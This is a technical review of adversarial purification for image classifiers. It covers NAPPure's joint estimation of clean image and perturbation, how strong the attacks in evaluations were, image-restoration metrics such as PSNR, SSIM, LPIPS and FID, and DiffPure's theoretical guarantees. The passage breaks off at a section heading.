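Leaving out any of the three terms lets in a different kind of wrong answer.

- The image prior, log p(x), favours natural images. Without it, the best explanation is usually that nobody attacked the picture, since x = x' fits perfectly and needs no perturbation.
- The perturbation prior, log p(δ), favours mild or typical changes. Without it, the search can explain x' as an extreme distortion of a very different image.
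- The reconstruction term, log p(x' | x, δ), requires the pair to reproduce the observed image. Without it, the search drifts towards whatever image the prior rates highest.

The perturbation depends on the image, but multiplying p(x) by p(δ) treats the two as independent. The prior p(δ) can describe how large or smooth perturbations tend to be, but not how they vary with the image.

### How NAPPure searches for the pair

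Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, turn the three terms into a loss to minimise:

E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁φ(δ) + λ₂‖x' − T(x, δ)‖²

D is the denoising network of a diffusion model, n is random noise and σ is its strength. A network trained to denoise natural images restores them more accurately than unnatural ones, so its average error (E denotes the average) can replace −log p(x). The penalty φ is smallest for the δ that leaves an image unchanged. The last term allows a small misfit, because strict equality makes the search difficult. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

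The search alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Start with x = x' and the δ that changes nothing.
2. Add fresh noise to x, with σ between 0.4 and 0.6, and denoise it.
3. Adjust x to reduce the denoising error and the misfit.
4. Adjust δ to reduce the penalty and the misfit.
5. Repeat, typically 500 times, then pass x to the classifier.

Nan and colleagues model three kinds of non-additive change:

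- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. δ is the grid of weights, called a kernel, and φ is its squared distance from the kernel that does nothing (1 in the centre, 0 elsewhere).
- Occlusion pastes a square patch over the picture. δ contains the patch's pattern, position and size, and φ is the size. Moving a patch by whole pixels gives no usable gradient, so they train a small network to imitate the pasting.
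- Distortion shifts pixels. δ contains a horizontal and a vertical shift for every pixel, and φ is their squared length. Each new value is a weighted average of the four original pixels around the shifted position.

Fixing T can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an additive perturbation has as many. A 5×5 blur kernel has only 25, and a 7×7 patch has 147 colour values plus its position and size. A distortion has 2,048 values, so it is much closer to the additive case. The attacker's shifts in these experiments varied smoothly across the picture, but the penalty does not favour smooth shifts.

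### Results with and without the attack type

The main tests use CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. Competing methods include the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues and LM ("likelihood maximization"), which adjusts the image to raise log p(x). LM comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023). The table gives robust accuracy, with the GTSRB results in the first five columns of figures.

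| Defence | Blur | Occlusion | Distortion | Additive | Average | CIFAR-10 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 13.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.7% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 47.9% | 37.3% | 36.5% |
| Diffusion purifier | 61.5% | 46.3% | 21.9% | 60.7% | 47.6% | 57.8% |
| LM | 53.3% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 79.1% | 38.7% | 44.9% |
| NAPPure, type known | 86.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 83.2% | 73.9% | 68.6% |
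| NAPPure, type unknown | 76.2% | 57.2% | 37.4% | 66.4% | 59.3% | 59.7% |

NAPPure's advantage is largest on traffic signs. Nan and colleagues suggest this may be because recognising signs depends on clear outlines. NAPPure lowers accuracy on clean signs only slightly, from 95% with no defence to about 94%.

But the standard version has to know which of the four types of change the attacker used. The two rival purifiers get no such help, so the fairer comparison is with the last row. That version includes all four types at once and replaces each with a blend,

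w · T(x, δ) + (1 − w) · x

where the search also chooses w, between 0 and 1. Its average on GTSRB is still well above the diffusion purifier's, but on CIFAR-10 the lead is only about two points, which is too small to mean much with 512 test images.

It did better against attacks that combined all four changes, each at reduced strength. On GTSRB its accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 37.1% for a version of NAPPure that chained the four types without blending, 30.0% for the diffusion purifier and 15.8% for LM.

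"Unknown" here means one of four listed types, and every attack in the tests came from that list. The defence would have to treat a tinted film, for example, as a large additive perturbation. *Unsupervised Imaging Inverse Problems with Diffusion Distribution Matching* (2025) shows that a defender could learn an unlisted transformation by comparing collections of clean and degraded images. But this takes at least hundreds of images, and an attacker can choose a new transformation for each picture.

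### Sensitivity to the two weights

Nan and colleagues published a grid of accuracies for distortion attacks on GTSRB. They used transfer attacks on the unprotected classifier to choose weights separately for each experiment, so the grid probably shows accuracy under transfer attacks.

| | λ₁ = 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₂ = 0 | 46% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 45% | 48% |
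| 0.1 | 53% | 51% | 46% | 36% | 30% | 26% |
| 1 | 49% | 54% | 55% | 29% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 48% | 57% | 46% | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 41% | 42% | 53% | 54% | 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 38% | 38% | 40% | 52% | 53% | 7% |

When λ₂ is 0, nothing connects x to δ, so the six runs in the top row are in effect repeats of the same purifier with the image prior alone. They score 45% to 48%. The best setting in the grid reaches 57%, so modelling the distortion adds about ten points here.

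Bad weights do far more harm than leaving the distortion out. If λ₁ is too large, δ stays close to zero and T(x, δ) is nearly x. The misfit term then pulls x back towards the attacked image, and accuracy falls to 4%. If λ₁ is too small, the search removes one distortion while introducing others. From λ₂ = 1 down, accuracy in each row peaks where λ₂ is 100 to 500 times λ₁. This makes sense because the optimiser rescales its gradients, so the updates to δ depend almost entirely on the ratio of the two weights.

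Accuracy also depends on the number of steps. Against occlusion on GTSRB, it was 63.5% after 100 steps, 72.3% after 200 and 74.2% after 500, but only 60.7% after 1,000. Nan and colleagues think the longer search over-optimises the perturbation. If the loss were lowest at the true image and perturbation, a longer search should not make the answer worse, so the defence depends partly on when the search stops.

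### The additive case

Suppose now that T(x, δ) = x + δ, and that the perturbation prior is flat: every δ in some set is equally likely. Suppose also that the set is large enough to contain any difference between two images. Then for any candidate x whatsoever, the defender can choose

δ = x' − x

The pair reproduces x' exactly, so the reconstruction term is at its maximum, and log p(δ) is the same for every candidate. That leaves only log p(x) to maximise.

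The observed image no longer appears in this objective, so, taken literally, the objective has the same best answer for a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a lorry. Nan and colleagues derive the reduction to show that earlier purifiers are special cases of their framework. The reduction also means that, in the additive case, only the perturbation prior makes the split between image and perturbation depend on the observed image.

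The most probable image would probably not be a good photograph either. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for images to which diffusion models assign very high likelihood and found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. When they blurred photographs of faces, the likelihood always rose, and it rose more with stronger blurring.

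Purifiers that maximise likelihood therefore need something else to hold them near the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) presents ScoreOpt, which starts from the same Bayesian formula. Its simplest version drops the reconstruction term on the grounds that the defender knows nothing about p(x' | x), so the input matters only as the starting point. With enough steps, the images gradually lost their meaning, and accuracy fell considerably on both clean and attacked images. Adding a penalty on ‖x − x'‖² preserved accuracy on clean images but greatly reduced it on attacked ones. The final version instead compares denoised copies of x and x', and its accuracy levelled off as the number of steps increased.

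Nan and colleagues say the reduced objective is exactly that of LM, but LM also keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the input. In Bayesian terms, this limit is a flat prior over a small set. Chen and colleagues found that robust accuracy first rose and then fell as they loosened the limit, and they suggest that a loose limit lets the search move into another class.

NAPPure's own additive version does not use a flat prior. Its penalty is φ(δ) = ‖δ‖², and for this penalty one can solve for δ directly. The best choice for a given x is

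δ = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · (x' − x)

and substituting it back leaves the loss

E‖D(x + σn; σ) − x‖² + λ₁λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂) · ‖x' − x‖²

With the weights used for CIFAR-10 (λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 5), δ is 98% of the difference between input and output, and the last term has a weight of about 0.1. If the search converges, estimating δ separately adds nothing, because the method is equivalent to an image prior plus a squared-error penalty, the same form as ScoreOpt's second version. The penalty depends only on the size of the change, so it does not distinguish an attack from texture. It may still help by limiting how far the image prior moves the output from the input. NAPPure scored 82.8% against additive attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.1% for LM.

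A more informative prior has to describe what attacks look like, as Thaker and colleagues' attack dictionary does. AAOpt, which Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe and extend, trains a second diffusion model on perturbations and minimises

−log p(x) − λ log p_pert(x' − x)

where p_pert is the learned prior. TARO itself is an image prior that combines denoised images from several noise levels. Under an attack that differentiated through the whole search, TARO kept 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself and 87.5% with the perturbation prior. That is a large gain, even for a test on 128 images. But on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, the perturbation prior lowered accuracy under a different attack from 72.3% to 67.3%. It also brings back the dependence on training attacks that a model of natural images was supposed to avoid.

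### Blurred content and hidden content

Blur and occlusion leave the defender with very different problems. A blurred picture still depends on every part of the original. In terms of waves, and ignoring the edges of the picture, blurring multiplies the coefficient at each frequency by a factor that depends on the kernel:

F'(u, v) = K(u, v) · F(u, v)

A defender who knows the kernel can divide by K wherever it isn't zero, but the result is unreliable where K is small. In a picture 32 pixels wide, a uniform 5×5 kernel reduces a wave that repeats 13 times across the width to about 2% of its amplitude. Dividing by 0.02 restores the wave but also multiplies any rounding error by about 50, so the defender also needs the image prior at those frequencies.

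The defender usually has to estimate the kernel too, and research on removing camera shake shows that this can fail. *Revisiting Bayesian Blind Deconvolution* (2013) describes earlier work showing that the most probable pair of image and kernel is generally the blurred photograph itself and a kernel that does nothing. This happens even with the true image prior if the kernel prior is flat. Karczewski and colleagues' results suggest that diffusion models also assign higher probability to blurry pictures, and NAPPure's kernel penalty favours no blur as well.

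NAPPure nevertheless raised accuracy under blur attacks on GTSRB from 57.4% to 86.9%. Its denoising error uses a narrow band of noise levels, so it may not share the likelihood's preference for blur. The penalty's weight was also only 0.001. *Convergence Analysis of MAP based Blur Kernel Estimation* (Cho and Lee, 2016) also shows that alternating searches like this one can favour the right kernel under certain conditions. The improvement did not carry over to ImageNet, where NAPPure scored 21.5% against blur, compared with 20.8% for the diffusion purifier.

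A safer approach is to estimate the kernel first. *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring* (2014) explains that a kernel has far fewer unknowns than an image, so a defender can estimate it well by averaging over all the images that could have produced the blurred one, instead of committing to one. *Kernel Diffusion* (2023) does something similar with a diffusion model. Even with good priors on both parts, a sharp result can still be wrong. In tests on blurred faces, *Plug-and-Play Posterior Sampling for Blind Inverse Problems* (2025) found that rival diffusion methods produced sharp faces that matched the originals less closely than its own method's did.

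Occlusion destroys the information under the patch. Two clean images that differ only there produce the same x', so no computation on x' can determine which was the original. The purifier has to fill in the missing part using the image prior. That may be harmless if the patch covers some sky, but if it covers the first digit of a speed limit, the purifier could produce a convincing sign with the wrong number. In the GTSRB tests, NAPPure's accuracy fell from 85.2% with 5×5 patches to 74.2% with 7×7 and 68.0% with 9×9, though a 9×9 patch covers only 8% of the picture.

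The occlusion test was also easier than a real attack because the attacker's patch was always in the centre, where NAPPure starts its search. The test therefore does not show whether the method could find a patch elsewhere.

### How strong the attacks were

The main NAPPure tests used APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is one of several attacks in AutoAttack. Nan and colleagues describe the attack as white-box, but they don't explain in the paper or its supplement how the attacker obtained gradients through as many as 500 optimisation steps. The method used can determine whether the attack succeeds.

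Suppose each step of a purifier is xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇L(xₜ), where L is the purifier's loss and η is the step size. The derivative of one step is

I − η∇²L(xₜ)

where I is the identity and ∇²L contains the second derivatives of L. An attacker has to multiply these together over all the steps. PyTorch, a common programming library, leaves out the second derivatives by default. Each factor is then simply I, which is the BPDA approximation.

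CLIPure, a purifier that optimises an image's representation in CLIP, had a published robust accuracy of 91.1% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 0.0% when Wesego and Rooshenas restored the missing derivatives. In their comparison, the stronger version of ScoreOpt scores 90.1% under BPDA but 65.6% under an attack that approximates the purifier's real gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that BPDA suits blurring and JPEG compression because they leave an image nearly unchanged, whereas diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

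Chen and colleagues had concluded that BPDA was sufficient, because exact gradients lowered the accuracy of their full defence only from 69.9% to 69.5%. But they had only enough memory to make this comparison for a single purification step, so it is weak evidence of what happens over 500 steps.

Some evidence suggests that the attacks on the defences compared with NAPPure were weak. Nan and colleagues report 79.1% robust accuracy for the diffusion purifier against additive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues had already reduced the robust accuracy of a version of that purifier to 44.5% at the same budget, using exact gradients and EOT. The two versions used different diffusion models, but the gap is very large. NAPPure also draws fresh noise at every step, and the paper does not mention using EOT. NAPPure's robust accuracy may therefore be well below the published figures for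 both additive and non-additive attacks.

Accuracy is also an indirect test of a method that claims to separate the image from the perturbation. Nan and colleagues show convincing pictures of restored signs, but they report no pixel error and do not compare the estimated kernels, patches and shifts with the ones the attacker used.

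## Measuring how well an image has been restored

In an experiment, researchers can measure how closely the restored image, x̂ = g(x'), matches the clean image, x, because they made the attack themselves and still have the original. Robust accuracy does not measure this similarity. The usual similarity measures respond to different kinds of error, and they can rank the same purifiers in opposite orders.

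### Pixel error and PSNR

The simplest measure is the ℓ2 error, ‖x̂ − x‖₂, which is the length of the residual. It grows with the size of the picture, so researchers often divide its square by the number of colour values to get the mean squared error (MSE). The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). For colour values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

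A higher PSNR means a smaller error, and halving the error at every pixel adds 6 dB.

If an attacker changes every colour value by 8/255, the MSE is (8/255)², or about 0.00098, and the attacked image has a PSNR of 30.1 dB before any denoising. The PSNR is 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 24.0 dB at 16/255. A denoiser must raise the PSNR above its starting value to bring the image closer to the original. For example, a PSNR of 28 dB after denoising an 8/255 attack means that the denoiser has increased the MSE by at least 60%. The starting PSNR is usually somewhat higher than these figures, because PGD changes some values by less than the limit and values near black or white have less room to change.

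Exceeding the PSNR threshold shows little by itself, because PSNR depends only on the size of the difference from the clean image. Brightening an image by eight intensity levels, adding a random pattern of ±8 and applying an FGSM attack at 8/255 all give about 30.1 dB, but only the attack is likely to change the predicted label. Liao and colleagues' pixel-trained denoiser raised PSNR by roughly 8 dB, yet the classifier did slightly worse because the remaining error grew as it passed through the classifier's layers.

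PSNR also doesn't depend on where the error is. If a purifier restores a 224-by-224 photograph exactly except for one 20-by-20 patch that is off by 50 steps, the PSNR is 35.1 dB, even if that patch contains the number on a speed-limit sign.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window and averages the results. In each window it is

SSIM = (2μμ̂ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂))

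where μ and μ̂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ̂² are their variances, s is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical images score 1. The same perturbation lowers SSIM more in smooth areas than in textured ones. With the usual constants, a ±8 pattern unrelated to the picture gives about 0.99 in a window whose values have a standard deviation of 50 steps, such as gravel, but about 0.59 where the standard deviation is 4, such as a clear sky. This roughly matches what people notice, but a classifier may be just as sensitive to the pattern in the gravel.

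Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images using a neural network. As *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes it, both images go through a network trained on ImageNet, such as VGG16. At several layers, LPIPS multiplies each channel of the activations by a learned weight and measures the difference between the two images' results. It averages these differences over the picture and adds up the layers to give a score, where lower means more similar. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that such features matched human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM did. But LPIPS averages over the picture too, and it misses differences that its network doesn't detect.

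The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images, not two images. An Inception classifier turns each image into a list of features, and each collection is summarised by the mean, m, and covariance matrix, C, of its features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This formula does not compare each restored image with its own original, so the FID would be zero even if a purifier produced exactly the original test images but returned the wrong one for every input.

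### Predictions and attribution maps

Gong and colleagues have the fullest scheme for measuring restoration. They wanted to recover the perturbation as well as the image, a task they call reverse engineering of deceptions (RED). They add their estimate, δ̂ = x' − x̂, to the true clean image to re-create the attack:

x̂' = x + δ̂

If δ̂ is accurate, the re-created image should fool the classifier in the same way as x' did. They then measure three things:

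- The pixel error is the average ℓ2 distance between x̂ and x.
- Prediction agreement is how often the classifier gives x̂ the same label as x, and how often it gives x̂' the same label as x'.
- Attribution agreement uses GradCAM, a tool that highlights the parts of an image that most support a given class. Gong and colleagues measure how far the highlighted regions overlap, again for both pairs of images.

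By the definitions above, x̂' − x' = x − x̂, so the pairs (x̂, x) and (x̂', x') always have the same pixel error. They can still get very different predictions, so predictions on the re-created attack provide information that pixel error does not.

A denoiser trained only on pixel error kept the classifier's clean prediction in just 42.8% of cases. Gong and colleagues' CDD-RED therefore adds two prediction losses:

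L = ‖x̂ − x‖₁ + λ · [CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x̂'), f(x'))]

CE is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's outputs for the two images diverge. The classifier, f, is a fixed VGG19 network, and λ is 0.025. Training also uses cropped images and composites of two images, but the prediction losses apply only where cropping or combining does not change the classifier's predictions.

The table compares CDD-RED with the pixel-trained denoiser and with Denoised Smoothing, an earlier method whose training covers pixel error and the clean prediction but not the re-created attack. The main test uses the same kinds of attack as the training set. The feature attack makes an image's internal features resemble another image's. The adaptive attack uses PGD with a budget of 20/255.

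| Test | Measure | Pixel loss only | Denoised Smoothing | CDD-RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | ℓ2 error | 9.32 | 19.19 | 13.04 |
| Main | Clean prediction kept | 42.8% | 86.6% | 85.7% |
| Main | Attacked prediction re-created | 72.0% | 72.5% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | ℓ2 error | 6.41 | 16.64 | 8.81 |
| AutoAttack | Clean prediction kept | 84.7% | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| AutoAttack | Attacked prediction re-created | 85.5% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
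| Feature attack | ℓ2 error | 5.51 | 16.14 | 7.99 |
| Feature attack | Clean prediction kept | 82.9% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Feature attack | Attacked prediction re-created | 27.0% | 35.8% | 63.5% |
| Adaptive attack | ℓ2 error | 9.76 | 16.21 | 12.24 |
| Adaptive attack | Clean prediction kept | 33.2% | 27.3% | 36.3% |
| Adaptive attack | Attacked prediction re-created | 51.2% | 55.4% | 57.1% |

The pixel-trained denoiser has the smallest pixel error in every test, while CDD-RED usually has the best predictions. The prediction losses account for most of the difference between them. Without these losses (λ = 0) but with the other training changes kept, the pixel error in the main test was 8.92, and the restored image got the same prediction as the clean image in 47.6% of cases. Adding the losses raised this agreement by about 38 points but also increased the pixel error.

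Denoised Smoothing restores the clean prediction about as well as CDD-RED in the main test, but it estimates the perturbation less accurately. The average distance between the classifier's logits for the re-created attacks and those for the real attacks was 150 for Denoised Smoothing and 78 for CDD-RED. CDD-RED also did better on the attribution maps.

None of the three denoisers does well against the adaptive attack. CDD-RED keeps the clean prediction in only 36.3% of cases, and a stronger attack might lower that further. But its pixel error is slightly smaller than in the main test, so pixel error alone would not show that the defence had mostly failed.

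### Accurate images and natural-looking images

A restored image can look completely natural and still differ from the original. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that fidelity and realism can conflict however one measures fidelity. They define distortion as the average dissimilarity between restored and original images. Realism depends on the distance between the distribution of restored images, p_X̂, and that of natural images, p_X. If an ideal observer sees one image and has to say whether it is natural or restored, the chance of being right is

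½ + ½ · d_TV(p_X, p_X̂)

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Perfect realism leaves the observer guessing. It doesn't require any restored image to match its original.

Suppose an attacked image fits two clean images, A and B, equally well, and let d be the distance between them. Returning their average gives a squared error of d²/4 whichever is correct, and this is the lowest possible average error. But the average of two sharp textures is usually a blur. A purifier that picks A or B at random always returns a natural image, but it is wrong half the time, so its average squared error is d²/2. This is twice the error of returning the average, which lowers the PSNR by 3 dB.

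Blau and Michaeli show that 3 dB is the most that perfect realism ever has to cost in squared error, compared with the most accurate restoration possible. One can achieve it by drawing an image at random from those that could have produced the observed one, in proportion to their probability. More generally, they define

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to average distortion ≤ D

and prove that P(D) never increases as D increases. Under a mild condition the curve is also convex, so near the lowest possible distortion, a small gain in accuracy costs a lot of realism. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the extension of this result to image compression.

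Returning the single most probable image doesn't avoid the problem. In an experiment with noisy images of digits, where some of the originals were blank, the most probable image was blank more often as the noise grew. When Blau and Michaeli compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs, the most accurate methods were not the most realistic under any of six distortion measures. They recommend always reporting both a measure of distortion and a measure of realism.

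The theorem assumes that the observed image x' does not determine the original, which means the split into clean image and perturbation is not identifiable. If only one clean image fits x', a purifier can return it and be both accurate and realistic, so the trade-off does not apply.

Realism may also make a purifier easier to attack. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) proves that the more realistic the outputs of a method without randomness are, and the more consistent with the degraded input, the more sensitive the method must be to some small changes in that input. The paper demonstrates this on image enlargement rather than on purifiers.

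### When the measures disagree

A restored image can have a small pixel error and still get the wrong label, as in Gong and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so no attacked image could be more than 1.74 from its original in ℓ2 distance. The pixel-trained denoiser left an average error of 0.94 but kept the clean prediction in only 9.9% of cases. Denoised Smoothing left an error of 4.50, more than twice the largest distance an attack could produce, but kept the clean prediction in 71.8% of cases.

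Another baseline ran PGD on the attacked image towards its true label. This isn't a usable defence because it requires knowing the label in advance, but it shows that recovering the correct label is weak evidence that the image has been restored. One version restored the clean prediction in 99.8% of cases but increased the average ℓ2 error from 20.6 to 27.5, because it added a second perturbation instead of removing the first. This was evident from the re-created attacks, which matched the real attacks' labels only 4.8% of the time. On the same test, CDD-RED restored the clean prediction in 83.2% of cases, matched the real attacks' labels in 97.4%, and reduced the error to 11.7.

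A useful defence can also restore the label while changing the image. *DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) describes a fast diffusion purifier that reached 75.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255. The purified images had a PSNR of only 26.0 dB, although the paper describes them as closely matching the clean images. The attacked images have a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB at that budget, so purification raised the MSE at least about tenfold. The purified images were slightly closer to the attacked images than to the clean ones by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

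The trade-off between fidelity and realism can't explain so large an error. Returning the attacked image unchanged already gives 36.1 dB, so in principle perfect realism is possible at 33.1 dB. (Diffusion purifiers often leave an image further from the original than the attack did.)

SSIM and LPIPS can disagree about whether a purifier helped at all. Huang and colleagues compared several purifiers with MANI-Pure on CIFAR-10 and, usefully, included the attacked images in the table. These are the results for attacks on one of their two CLIP models:

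| Images compared with the clean ones | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.820 | 0.440 |
| Purified by REAP | 0.804 | 0.255 |
| Purified by Nie and colleagues' method | 0.834 | 0.211 |
| Purified by FreqPure | 0.917 | 0.121 |
| Purified by MANI-Pure | 0.927 | 0.113 |

REAP removed a large part of the damage as measured by LPIPS, but made the images slightly worse as measured by SSIM. One possible reason is that an attack disturbs neural features far more than the visible picture, so the attacked image starts with a very bad LPIPS score that almost any purifier can improve.

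FID can stay low while a purifier replaces details. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to reconstruct brain scans while deliberately putting false tissue into one to three small patches, together covering less than 3% of the scan. In one version, FID rose only from 0.32 to 0.36, but the overlap between the reconstructed and true tissue regions within the patches fell from 0.86 to 0.37. Two experts who tried to tell these scans from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. In other examples, images with false details got better PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS scores than correct images with a slight blur.

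*Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) criticises PSNR and SSIM for penalising plausible departures from the original, and LPIPS for ranking GAN outputs above diffusion outputs that people prefer. That may be a fair objection when the aim is to make an enlarged photograph look good, but a plausible departure is still an error when the aim is to recover what the attacker changed.

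### Attacks on the measures

Learned measures are neural networks, so they have adversarial examples too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes images that look very different from a photograph but that LPIPS rates as close to it. Small changes to a picture could also make LPIPS rate it as far from the original. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the resulting distance was about three times the average distance between two images in the dataset.

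*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested similarity measures by using them to pick which of two images is more like a third. Among the cases where the result had matched people's choice, FGSM and PGD attacks reversed about 80% of the results for LPIPS but only about 30% for plain ℓ2 distance.

More recent measures have the same weakness. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found that attacks at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of DreamSim, a leading learned measure, from 96.2% to 0.5% on a similar task. The accuracy of a measure built on an adversarially trained CLIP model fell only from 95.0% to 87.2%. Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), in *BiRQA*, tested how closely LPIPS's rankings of distorted images match human ratings. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.24 under AutoAttack at 8/255.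 Their adversarial training raised the correlation under attack to 0.53.

These attacks target the measure directly, which an attacker trying to fool a classifier has no particular reason to do. But a purifier can exploit a measure by accident if its training loss resembles the measure. RDP, for example, learns to match VGG features, so a good LPIPS score from a VGG network would be weaker evidence for RDP than for a purifier trained differently. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting nine measures of image quality, and it warns that FID is unreliable on small sets of adversarial images.

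### What a complete report would contain

A purification paper should give the error of the attacked images next to that of the restored ones, on the same scale. Gong and colleagues do this in their test of PGD towards the true label, where the ℓ2 error falls from 20.6 to 11.7. The row labelled as adversarial in the DBLP paper compares the purified images with the attacked ones, so it does not give the error before purification.

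Evaluations should report the effect on clean images separately, since most images that reach a purifier in ordinary use will be clean. Gong and colleagues tested CDD-RED on an equal mixture of attacked, randomly noisy and clean photographs, and it raised overall accuracy from 63.1% to 89.1%. But a combined score can hide damage to the clean images that accuracy and PSNR for those images alone would show.

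For a method that claims to separate the image from the perturbation, the report should also compare δ̂ with δ. One simple measure is the relative error,

‖δ̂ − δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

which is 1 for a purifier that does nothing, because its δ̂ is zero. From the average errors above, CDD-RED's relative error under PGD is roughly 0.57, so even a fairly successful estimate is wrong by more than half the size of the perturbation. For DBLP's purified images the ratio would be about 3 or more, which means that most of the difference image is the purifier's own work. Re-creating the attack adds a second check. Against one unfamiliar type of attack, which limits how far brightness can move across the picture, CDD-RED kept the clean prediction in 97.5% of cases but re-created the attacked prediction in only 37.5%.

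Reports should give the worst cases as well as the averages, both across images and within them. The PGD attacks in Gong and colleagues' dataset ranged in strength from 1/255 to almost 40/255, so one average covers both nearly invisible changes and very obvious ones. Within an image, the worst patch may matter more than the rest. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a body scan in which an enlargement network drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The method compares small patches with the reference scan at each spatial frequency, and flags a patch if it stops matching the reference at too low a frequency. A similar check would suit purifiers, at least in experiments where the original is available.

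Finally, the report should give robust accuracy under an adaptive attack, along with the image measures calculated on the same attacked images. A separate attack could choose δ to make the restored image as inaccurate as possible, rather than to change the predicted label. Kc and colleagues cite earlier work in which tiny changes to raw scan data caused reconstruction networks to produce false structures.

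## Diffusion purification: removing the perturbation or rewriting the image

Several of the purifiers described so far, such as FreqPure and MANI-Pure, build on DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues. Measurements of its output show that DiffPure replaces the attacked image with a similar new one, which is further from the original than the attacked image was. Its name and most descriptions of it suggest instead that it removes the perturbation.

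### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, the developer adds Gaussian noise to photographs, at strengths from barely visible to overwhelming, and a network learns to predict the noise in each one. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

DiffPure starts partway along this path:

1. It fades the attacked image slightly and adds noise: x_t = √α · x' + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is standard Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the time t rises from 0 to 1.
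2. It runs the learned process backwards from t to 0. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

The main choice is how much noise to add in the first step, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the picture. Nie and colleagues mostly used a diffusion time of t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.15 for ImageNet. At t = 0.1, each colour value in the noisy image typically differs from the clean one by about 41 steps out of 255, while the attacker can change it by at most 8.

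Each half of the process also has a deterministic version, which adds no random noise. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) point out in *Purify++* that a purifier using the deterministic version for both halves returns the input exactly, perturbation included. A diffusion purifier therefore has to discard information to remove the perturbation, but it has no model of δ for identifying which information came from the attacker.

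### What the theorems promise

Nie and colleagues justify the first step with a theorem. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. They prove that the KL divergence between p_t and q_t keeps falling as t increases, unless the two are already the same. They conclude that the noise washes out the perturbation.

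The theorem holds for any two collections of images, so adding noise also makes the distributions of cat and dog photographs more alike. It also applies only to distributions, not to individual images. Suppose two pictures, A and B, are equally common, and an attacker turns every A into B and every B into A. The clean and attacked distributions are identical before any noise is added, even though every image has been replaced with the wrong one. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image will belong to the right class.

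Even a perfect diffusion model could rewrite the image, because its reverse process would draw at random from all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and the original is only one of them.

A second theorem does concern individual images. If the network's outputs are bounded, then with high probability

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + A(t) + B(t)

where A and B are zero at t = 0 and grow with t. The bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it never promises an image closer to the original than the attacked one. For CIFAR-10 at t = 0.1, A alone is at least about 13 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, whereas a typical attack at 8/255 has a length of about 1.1. Nie and colleagues nevertheless write of some example faces that the purified images "match the clean images".

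### Distance from the original

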